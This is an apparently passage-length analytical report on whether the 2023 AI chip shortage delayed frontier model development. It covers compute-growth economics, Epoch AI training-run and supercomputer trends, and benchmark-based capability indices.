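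Any cut to R&D would probably have fallen mainly on experiments. Developers test new training methods and model designs on a small scale before committing to a large run, and together these tests use a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases the finding in its title partly on the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI found the same pattern at OpenAI in 2024. A company can also postpone or shrink a few hundred experiments without outsiders noticing, whereas customers would notice a late product.

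There is little direct testimony about how the shortage affected experiments. One anonymous source told Pascal that Microsoft was rationing GPUs among its own employees, who had to queue for them. The source thought OpenAI was taking most of the supply. If so, OpenAI's research was getting chips at the expense of Microsoft's, and Microsoft was not then a leading developer of language models.

Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora and at the time a member of OpenAI's board, made the broadest claim. He said the shortage of GPUs and TPUs was limiting product launches and model training in ways that were "not visible", and expected progress to speed up once supply met demand. D'Angelo was well placed to know, but he gave no examples, and his claim is hard to check because outsiders couldn't see the effects he described.

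Altman gave a similar explanation in 2024, when a Reddit user asked why OpenAI's next models were taking so long. He said the models had become quite complex and limited computing capacity was slowing the company down, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*. The queue for the H100 had mostly cleared by then. In August 2025 he said OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had about ten times as much computing power at that point as at the end of 2023, if its capacity grew steadily between Epoch AI's year-end estimates.

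The repetition makes the general complaints from 2023 weak evidence of an unusual shortage. A fast-growing AI company can nearly always use more chips, and saying so helps it raise money for data centres and convince investors that its products are popular. Altman's list of specific delayed features is better evidence because customers could see that the features were missing.

### Delayed training runs

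None of these statements identifies a frontier training run that started late, used fewer chips or stopped early because of the shortage. Altman had said in May 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he doesn't seem to have blamed a lack of chips. At the London meeting he said OpenAI's models would probably double or triple in size each year, after growing by a factor of millions in a few years. According to Habib, he expected slower growth because the earlier pace couldn't be sustained, and he didn't connect this with the shortage.

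By the end of 2023 OpenAI probably had enough chips for a run of that size. If tripling a model's size triples its training compute, GPT-4's successor needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 25,000 H100s, a quarter of OpenAI's computing power at the end of the year, would take about 70 days. OpenAI would still have had to take the chips from other work and connect them in one place. The run would have been much harder earlier in the year, since Nvidia had delivered only about 100,000 Hopper chips to all its customers by April.

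Other developers also used only a small part of their chips for their largest runs. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That was about a tenth of the H100s Meta bought in 2023 alone, by Omdia's estimate. Inflection, which expected to have 22,000 by December, had used 3,500 for a model it considered equivalent to GPT-3.5. A developer that needs a tenth or a quarter of its chips for its most important project can protect that project from a moderate shortage by cutting back elsewhere.

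That argument is weaker for developers with fewer chips, and Anthropic may have been the most exposed. It rented its computing power from Amazon and Google, the two clouds that may have received smaller allocations from Nvidia. But it could also use Google's TPUs, and by the end of 2024 it had about half as much computing power as OpenAI. There is no reliable figure for 2023, so the size of its shortfall is unknown.

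### Who waited longest

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Other buyers had a harder time getting chips. Omdia reported that Dell, Lenovo and HPE, which build servers for ordinary businesses, couldn't get enough chips to fill their orders, and that some waits had reached 52 weeks. Palazzolo reported that venture capital firms were offering start-ups access to GPUs to persuade them to accept investment.

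Many of the start-ups in Pascal's account were training language models from scratch, on three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million for a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs. Training GPT-4 had probably taken at least 10,000 A100s, so most of these companies weren't going to overtake OpenAI or Google even if their chips had arrived on time. University researchers, who had even less money, were presumably in a similar position.

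A shortage among these groups could still have slowed the frontier indirectly. Start-ups and universities train researchers and publish methods that the large developers later use, and a few small companies grow into serious rivals. Any slowdown from this would take longer to appear than the effects of a postponed training run, and would be harder to trace to the shortage. The shortage may also have pushed some of these groups towards more efficient methods, as Kahn suggests when he describes open-source developers getting similar results with much less computing power.

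## How much delay should a shortfall of that size cause?

Buyers in late 2023 went without 15–23% of the computing power they wanted. A shortfall of that size should have delayed frontier developers by about two months, with a plausible range of one to five months. These figures come from a simple economic model of AI progress, whose weakest part is the link between chips and better training methods.

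### From compute to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* to estimate how long AI progress would be delayed if developers' compute grew more slowly. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate.

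Let Y be the time horizon, C the training compute and E the compute that a developer spends on experiments. A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as researchers find methods that get more out of each operation. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half as many operations. Time horizon depends on the product of the two, which researchers call effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

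F can be any smooth function. The equation for efficiency comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ measures how much discovery speeds up when researchers have more compute for experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate settles down once the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run:

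growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that developers divide R&D compute between experiments and training in constant proportions. Training and experimental compute then both grow as fast as the total, and the equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If γ and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth of R&D compute halves the growth of time horizon.

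### A worked example

The growth rates in these equations are natural logarithms (ln), so that two years of fivefold growth count as twice one year's. Suppose that a developer's R&D compute would have grown fivefold in a year with ample chips but grew only threefold. Its progress as a share of normal is:

ln 3 / ln 5 = 1.10 / 1.61 = 68%

The developer loses the other 32% of the year, or 3.8 months. The constants γ and λ/β cancel out, so the delay depends only on the two growth figures.

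| Growth with ample chips | Actual growth | Compute missing at year's end | Progress as share of normal | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 4× | 20% | 86% | 1.7 |
| 5× | 3× | 40% | 68% | 3.8 |
| 5× | 2× | 60% | 43% | 6.8 |
| 4× | 3× | 25% | 79% | 2.5 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 17% | 83% | 2.0 |
| 3× | 2× | 33% | 63% | 4.4 |

The delay is short because compute normally grows fast. At fivefold growth per year, a developer missing 20% of its compute makes up the difference in less than two months. The same shortfall causes a longer delay when normal growth is slower.

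The 3.8-month example assumes a 40% shortfall, which is more severe than what the average buyer faced. Applying the model to a shortfall of 15–23% requires a figure for normal compute growth. In Whitfill and colleagues' data on OpenAI, R&D compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. Time horizons in METR's wider sample doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's R&D compute grew at that pace, a 15–23% shortfall would cause a delay of 1.6 to 2.6 months. Using the 2.3-fold average annual growth in the stock of Nvidia chips raises the top of the range to 3.8 months, and using fivefold growth lowers the bottom to 1.2.

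These figures assume that a developer spreads its shortfall evenly over all its work. If half of its chips serve users and it keeps all of them there, a 20% overall shortfall becomes a 40% shortfall in R&D, which is a delay of about five months at 3.3-fold growth a year. This could have happened at OpenAI, since Altman has stated a preference for inference.

The waiting-time calculation gave two to five months for an ordinary buyer, which is close to these results. If every chip had reached a developer three months late, its compute and, in this model, its capability would have followed the same path three months later. The wait is an upper limit on the delay, because developers kept using the chips they already owned and Nvidia served some of them early.

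The delay can also shrink over time. If a developer's compute later reaches the level it would have had without the shortfall, the developer can train models as large as it otherwise would have, and its research gradually catches up. OpenAI's compute grew faster in 2024 than the world's stock of Nvidia chips, so the company may have recovered part of any lost time that year.

### How well the evidence supports the model

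Whitfill and colleagues tested the prediction that time horizon rises by a constant percentage for each 1% increase in training compute when algorithms stay the same. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each include very different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. For most of the 30 data points, they estimated time horizons from scores on other tests. They measured the Llama models directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

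A single slope, shared by both families and all the tests, explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences in level between the groups (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, which was too little for the biggest one. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949 and gave a slope, γ, of about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

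That result supports the link between training compute and capability over about four orders of magnitude. It matters less for the shortage than for long-range forecasts, because γ cancels out of the delay in months. The delay would also be the same if the relationship were curved, since the developer with fewer chips would reach the same points on the curve a little later.

The delay depends much more on the equation for algorithmic efficiency, and the Llama and Qwen models can't be used to test that equation because their developers' methods barely varied within each family. The main evidence for it is that compute and time horizon both grew steadily for years. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that compute and software improved together over that period, so larger compute budgets may have made possible the gains that researchers credit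 to better software. Staff and spending also grew, and would fit the same trend.

Several of the model's assumptions affect the 3.8-month figure:

- **No labour constraint.** Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic research. In an appendix they add researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI grew about 1.6-fold a year, and find that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45%, not 50%.
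- **Steady state.** The long-run equation for efficiency holds only after research has adjusted to a new level of compute. Whitfill and colleagues put half of that adjustment at a matter of months, but the shortage itself lasted only about a year.
- **Constant proportions.** A developer short of chips can protect its largest training run and cut experiments instead.
- **No self-sustaining software loop.** The model excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research enough to make progress independent of compute. This is a safe assumption for 2023, when AI contributed little to research. Even in September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated that the effect was still too weak to sustain itself.

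The next table applies the first three adjustments, one at a time, to the year in which compute grew threefold instead of fivefold. It sets λ/β to 0.95, Whitfill and colleagues' value for OpenAI. The gradual case also sets λ to 1, so that doubling experimental compute doubles the speed of discovery. In the last row, training starts at a tenth of R&D compute, which is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024.

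| Version of the model | Months lost |
|---|---|
| Compute only, long-run equation | 3.8 |
| Researchers supply one-third of research input | 3.6 |
| Researchers supply two-thirds of research input | 3.3 |
| Efficiency adjusts gradually | 2.8 |
| Developer protects its largest training run | 2.1 |

There are two rows for researchers because sources disagree about their weight. Whitfill and colleagues give researchers about two-thirds, citing *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. A summary of that essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the two-thirds to compute instead, and only that weighting reproduces the essay's value of λ/β. The choice changes the delay in the example by about a week.

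Every adjustment shortens the delay, and some would apply together, so 3.8 months is best treated as a high estimate for that example.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity above 1 means the inputs are substitutes, so a developer with fewer chips can compensate with more or better-organised researchers. Below 1, they are complements, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more chips.

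Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far the companies shifted towards compute as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade.

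They got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they counted total research compute, the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, the elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it points to near-perfect complements.

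The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much for research as for training. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments, a much larger share than this implies. A constant error in the ratio would do little harm, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could badly distort the second result. The first result is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute was calculated another way. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

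The elasticity matters a great deal in the debate the paper was written for, over whether vast numbers of AI researchers could push progress ahead without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which the elasticity is about 0.8 and unlimited superintelligent researchers speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

The elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers matters far less for a shortage of about 20%. Suppose chips and researchers each account for half of research spending, and a developer loses 20% of its chips while its staff stays the same. Its research effort falls by 10% with an elasticity of 2.58, by 11% with Forethought's 0.8, and by 20% with an elasticity of zero. At 3.3-fold growth, the total delay is 1.7 months for a 10% fall in research effort and 2.2 months for a 20% fall. Even if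 researchers can substitute well for chips, a developer can't offset a sudden shortage this way, because it can't hire and train enough researchers within a few months.

Under Whitfill and Wu's second version, a developer that protects its largest training run during the shortage also has compute for fewer experiments of that size. In the example of threefold growth, with a tenth of R&D compute going to training at first, ample chips would leave enough experimental compute for nine experiments the size of the final run. If the developer keeps the full-sized run during the shortage, it has enough for five. If it shrinks the run in proportion, it still has enough for nine experiments of the new size, but the final model is smaller.

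### How much compute new methods need

The effect on research also depends on how much compute it takes to invent a better method. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (pretraining is the main stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text). He estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

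Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible for a team limited to either eight H100s or the number of operations OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. He concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The compute used to develop new methods was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need only about 1,000 H100s, or about 1% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2023.

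Taken literally, this would mean that the shortage barely affected algorithmic research at the frontier and caused delay only by making training runs smaller or later. In the central case of a 20% shortfall and 3.3-fold growth, the estimated delay would then fall from 2.2 months to a little over one.

But Barnett counted only published experiments. He had no data on failed experiments, on methods that companies such as OpenAI keep secret, or on much of the later work that checks whether a method still helps in a large model. If that work uses most of the compute, a developer could invent a method on eight chips and still need thousands to find out which of its hundred ideas was worth using. Epoch AI's estimate that experiments take most R&D compute suggests that frontier developers work this way. Barnett also gave every innovation equal weight, so the half that needed more compute could have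 produced most of the gains.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) provides evidence that it did. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade, and found that together these innovations raised training efficiency less than tenfold. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. When they extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the gain was about 3,360-fold, and 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes that help more as runs get bigger. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and the other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on.

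They warn that limits on compute, including a limited chip supply, could therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially. Some methods look useless in small tests, so a developer without enough chips may never discover them. However, they extrapolate a long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters to frontier models, which in 2023 had hundreds of billions or more.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when training runs are large enough to exploit them, so that capability grows with the square of training compute. In that case, the expected delay from a one-year shortage is no longer than in the proportional model. Squaring doubles the growth rate with or without a shortage, so a developer whose training compute grew threefold instead of fivefold would still make 68% of normal progress.

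### Whether scarcity sped up efficiency work

Developers with too few chips have a strong reason to use them more efficiently. Barnett thinks that strict limits could push researchers to pursue methods that take less compute to develop and to stop unpromising experiments earlier. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that recent methods may work best at large scale because developers expected to keep scaling up, and that a long-term constraint would lead developers to look for methods suited to small training runs.

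There is room for such gains. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several innovations on two sizes of small language model and found that those that don't depend on scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. They also point to DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, against 30.8 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with comparable or better results. The comparison is rough, since the companies used different chips and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A ban with no end in sight is a much stronger incentive to redesign a research programme than a wait of several months.

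A modest gain in efficiency would have offset the shortage. A developer whose training run was 20% smaller than planned would need methods 25% more efficient to get the same result. Efficiency has been improving about threefold a year, so a 25% gain takes about 2.4 months at the usual pace. To catch up within a year, researchers would have had to improve efficiency about a fifth faster than usual, with fewer chips for their experiments.

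The frontier developers probably didn't manage that. They were already trying to make training cheaper before the shortage, because each doubling of efficiency saved them a lot of money, and TSMC was telling its customers to expect the shortage to ease within 12 to 18 months. A research programme to cope with scarcity would have produced results just as the chips arrived.

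## Did the largest training runs fall behind their trend?

The largest training runs were behind their trend for most of 2024. If training compute had kept growing fourfold a year after GPT-4, the largest run by July 2024 would have used nearly three times as much compute as any known run had. That put the frontier about nine months behind the trend. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used enough compute to return to it.

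Nine months is longer than the one to five months of delay that the missing chips would be expected to cause. The estimates for individual runs are also too rough to show an effect of about two months.

### How Epoch AI measures the trend

The usual figure for growth in training compute comes from Epoch AI, which estimates the FLOP used to train each notable model and plots it against release date on a logarithmic scale, where constant yearly growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Growth rates are similar if the cutoff is the top one or the top 20.

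| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Frontier | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Frontier language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| OpenAI's largest | 2017 to May 2024 | 5× | 3–10× |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |

Epoch AI summarizes these as growth of four to five times a year. The 4.2× figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used a great deal of compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the figure to 3.3×.

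With only two years of data, the interval in the last row runs from 1.5× to 11.8×, which is compatible with both a severe slowdown and a sharp acceleration. The calculations below therefore extend the longer trend and compare individual models with it.

The trend also includes GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so a slowdown in 2023 would have lowered it slightly. That is probably a minor problem, because an earlier Epoch AI study found about fourfold annual growth for notable models from 2010 to 2022, before the shortage began.

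### The largest runs from GPT-4 to Grok 3

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These are its estimates for the most relevant runs.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Epoch AI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and training time | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Chips and test scores | Low precision |
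| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Model size and amount of text | High precision |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Chips, training time and xAI's statements | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Test scores | Low precision |

The Llama figure is the easiest to check. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

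OpenAI and Google publish much less, so Epoch AI has to estimate their training compute from leaked or partial details about the hardware, or from test scores. Models trained with more compute generally score higher, so Epoch AI fits a curve to models whose compute is known and reads off the compute that matches another model's score. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by a factor of five. If compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 2.2 equals about seven months of growth.

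The figure for GPT-4.5 is the most doubtful in the table. Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers lists a site in Goodyear, Arizona, with about 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI suspects that it was one of the main places where OpenAI trained the model. At 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would perform the table's 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three weeks, and about 3 × 10²⁶ in three months. Epoch AI also groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model when it guesses at the size of another company's run. The true figure could well be several times the one in the table.

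By the end of 2024, about nine other models on Epoch AI's list had been trained with at least as much compute as GPT-4, including models from Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's Zhipu and ByteDance. None had used more than about 2.4 times as much. The shortage didn't stop companies with far fewer chips than Microsoft from reaching GPT-4's scale, but no training run in the 14 months after Gemini Ultra is known to have used more compute than it did.

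### The gap in months

A model's gap is the time since the trend line passed its size:

gap in months = 12 × ln(predicted compute / actual compute) / ln(yearly growth)

Llama 3.1 was 11 months behind a trend of 4× growth a year from GPT-4. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the trend reaches 1.39 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2024. Llama 3.1 used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives a lag of 12 × ln(13.9 / 3.8) / ln 4 months.

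That gap is Meta's, and Meta had never held the record for the largest training run. Gemini Ultra was still the largest known run in July 2024, and its 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP was only nine months behind the trend at that date. Nine months is the better measure of how far the frontier had fallen behind.

GPT-4 may have been unusually large for its time, in which case a trend line that starts from it would be too high. The line can instead start from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 4× a year, that line reaches 1.4 × 10²⁵ by March 2023, which would make GPT-4 three months early. At 5× it reaches 2.7 × 10²⁵, which would make GPT-4 two months late. The next table gives the gap under all four assumptions, with negative numbers for models ahead of the line.

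| Model | From GPT-4 at 4× | From GPT-4 at 5× | From GPT-3 at 4× | From GPT-3 at 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Gemini Ultra | 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| Largest known run in July 2024 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Grok 3 | −4 | 0 | −7 | 2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 14 | 15 | 11 | 17 |

Choosing a different trend line shifts the results by several months but doesn't change the pattern. Gemini Ultra was close to the trend, the frontier was 6 to 12 months behind it in the summer of 2024, and Grok 3 closed the gap. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the size of the largest run grew 4.9-fold a year, at the top of Epoch AI's range.

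Some of the gap in 2024 exists because the trend line rises every day while the record stays level until somebody beats it, so the frontier appears to fall further behind until the next record. Among the record models Epoch AI names, the next after GPT-3 was Nvidia and Microsoft's Megatron-Turing NLG, about 16 months later. The 14-month wait between Gemini Ultra and Grok 3 was not unusual by that standard, although far more companies were now trying to set the record.

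The recovery also depends heavily on xAI. If GPT-4.5 took only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, OpenAI's largest run grew just 1.8-fold per year after GPT-4, and the frontier without xAI was still more than a year behind the trend. If GPT-4.5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two companies returned to the trend in the same month, and the recovery is much more convincing.

### Which models could missing chips have affected?

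Epoch AI's database gives a first operating date for many clusters, so it shows most of the lag between chip delivery and the release of a model trained on those chips.

| Model | Chips | Cluster running by | Release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25,000 A100s | April 2022 | March 2023 | 10.5 |
| Inflection-2 | 5,000 H100s | July 2023 | November 2023 | 3.8 |
| Gemini Ultra | About 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 | August 2023 | December 2023 | 3.6 |
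| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,000 H100s | March 2024 | July 2024 | 4.4 |
| Grok 3 | 100,000 H100s, later 200,000 Hopper chips | September 2024 | February 2025 | 5.5 |

GPT-4 took much longer than the others because OpenAI spent about seven months on testing and preparation after finishing its training in August 2022.

The shorter lags are probably underestimates. Epoch AI usually dates a cluster by its first public report, which can come weeks or months after the cluster starts running, and the database has no delivery dates. If installing the chips takes another one to three months, a chip delivered to a frontier developer would contribute to a release five to nine months after delivery, or up to 14 months if testing took as long as it did for GPT-4.

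Chips were hardest to get in the autumn of 2023. With a lag of five to nine months, the shortage would have most affected models released between February and August 2024. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Grok 2 all came out in that period. Epoch AI estimates that they were trained with between 1.6 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a third to a fifth of what the trend line from GPT-4 predicts for their release dates. Training compute was therefore furthest below the trend in this period, as it should have been if the shortage was the cause.

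GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 also fit the trend, but they are weaker evidence that the shortage didn't slow training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 before the shortage began. Google trained Gemini Ultra on an older generation of its own chips and already had 32,768 of them running in Oklahoma in May 2022, so a wait for H100s could hardly have delayed that run. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 relied on clusters that opened in the autumn of 2024, when the wait for an H100 had been short for months. The shortage could have delayed those two models only indirectly, by pushing back the smaller runs and experiments that came before them.

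### How many chips an on-trend run needed

The chip shortage fits the timing of the gap but not its size. To match the trend line from GPT-4, a model released in July 2024 needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of their rated speed, 40,000 H100s would take 100 days to do that. With two months for testing, training would have had to start in mid-February 2024.

The largest buyers had that many chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, so the run would have used 39% of its computing power. Without the shortage, OpenAI might have had 121,000 to 134,000, and the same run would have used 30–33%. The extra chips would have made the decision easier, but they probably wouldn't have determined whether OpenAI did a run of this size.

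Meta came even closer. In March 2024 it announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, and it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips. Together, the clusters could have done 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 82 days. Splitting a run between sites is difficult, though Google did it for Gemini Ultra. Meta had reasons other than the supply of H100s for using only a third of those chips, and the same may be true of other developers.

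Developers can also make up for missing chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. Llama 3.1 needed roughly 67 days with its chips running at 40% of their rated speed. With 20% fewer chips it would have needed 84 days, two and a half weeks longer. Meta would have needed eight months to reach the trend in training compute with the chips it used.

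If a 20% shortfall cut the largest run's compute by the full 20%, the run would fall 1.9 months behind a trend of 4× growth a year, about a fifth of the nine-month gap.

This estimate could be too low, because a large run needs its chips in one place and on one network. A developer that received 40,000 H100s in small batches at several sites would have had enough chips but could not have started the run. If it had to wait for the last batch, the run would have been delayed by the full waiting time, which was two to five months for an ordinary buyer. Even a five-month delay would leave about half of the nine-month gap unexplained, and few companies ordering 40,000 H100s were ordinary buyers, so their waits may have been shorter. Developers may also have kept their runs small for reasons unrelated to chips.

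This data can't reveal a delay as short as two months. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a two-month delay makes a run about 21% smaller, while Epoch AI's estimates based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The comparison can therefore show only that the shortage didn't stop the growth of training compute for long.

### Did the largest supercomputers stop growing?

Data on the size of AI supercomputers are more direct evidence about chips than the models are, since a cluster must exist before a developer can train a model on it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Among systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened, the fitted trend shows performance in 16-bit arithmetic growing 2.5-fold a year. About half of this growth came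 from using more chips and half from better ones.

The next table compares the main record-holders from the database with a line that starts at GPT-4's cluster and grows 2.5-fold a year.

| System | Running by | Size (H100-equivalents) | Months behind the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GPT-4 cluster | April 2022 | 7,900 | 0 |
| Tesla's H100 cluster | August 2023 | 10,000 | 13 |
| Microsoft's Azure Eagle | November 2023 | 14,400 | 11 |
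| Meta's two H100 clusters (each) | March 2024 | 24,576 | 8 |
| xAI's Colossus | September 2024 | 100,000 | −5 |
| Colossus after expansion | February 2025 | 200,000 | −9 |

The record for the largest known training run hardly rose between April 2022 and August 2023. But about 11 of those 16 months came before GPT-4's release and the rush for H100s, so the shortage can't have caused most of the pause. A more likely cause is that the H100 was about to replace the A100, so companies had little reason to build another huge A100 cluster.

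During the shortage, the record chip count grew from 10,000 in August 2023 to 24,576 the following March, a rate of more than fivefold a year, and then quadrupled in six months. The shortage may have delayed the first large H100 clusters by a few months and so prolonged the earlier pause, but it did not cause a second one.

The first half of the table depends on how the chips are compared. Epoch AI converts A100s to H100s using the fastest arithmetic that each supports, which makes GPT-4's cluster equal to 7,900 H100s. With Pascal's figure for 16-bit training speed, it would equal about 10,900, and Tesla's cluster would not have set a record. In 16-bit performance, the US government's Frontier supercomputer already matched Azure Eagle in May 2022, so the pause would last until Meta's clusters opened in March 2024.

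Pilz and colleagues also compared the speed of company-owned supercomputers with the speed needed for the largest training runs. The required speed grew 3.4-fold a year and the supercomputers' speed grew 3.0-fold, a difference that was not statistically significant. They found that the leading company systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. That suggests developers had room for bigger runs, but the margin was much narrower for some models. By the same method, GPT-4's cluster was only about 2.5 times as fast as its run required.

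The main weakness of the series is its coverage. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it includes only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and they found a matching system for about half of the 25 largest training runs. The series includes 43% of Meta's H100s but about 5% of Google's and none of Amazon's, so the largest cluster of 2023 could be one that nobody announced.

In July 2023 Amazon began offering clusters of up to 20,000 H100s. Epoch AI leaves them out of its main analysis because they were probably several separate systems. If Amazon had 20,000 chips in a single cluster that month, the record was less than three months behind the trend, rather than about a year.

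## Did model releases and test scores fall behind their trend?

Test scores at the frontier barely rose from March 2023 to February 2024. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's combined index for about a year, and Claude 3 Opus, the first model to overtake it, scored only a third of a point higher. How far the frontier fell behind its trend depends on where the trend line starts. If the line starts at GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus was about ten months behind. If it starts at some earlier models, GPT-4 was eight or nine months ahead of trend and Claude 3 Opus was only one to three months behind.

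The missing chips should have caused a delay of about two months. Neither the index nor METR's time horizons could reliably reveal a delay shorter than about five months, so the scores can't confirm or rule out the two-month estimate.

### How the index combines tests

A single test (a benchmark) is useful for only a year or two. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the much later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on the older WinoGrande. Neither test can track progress from one period to the other. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

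score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

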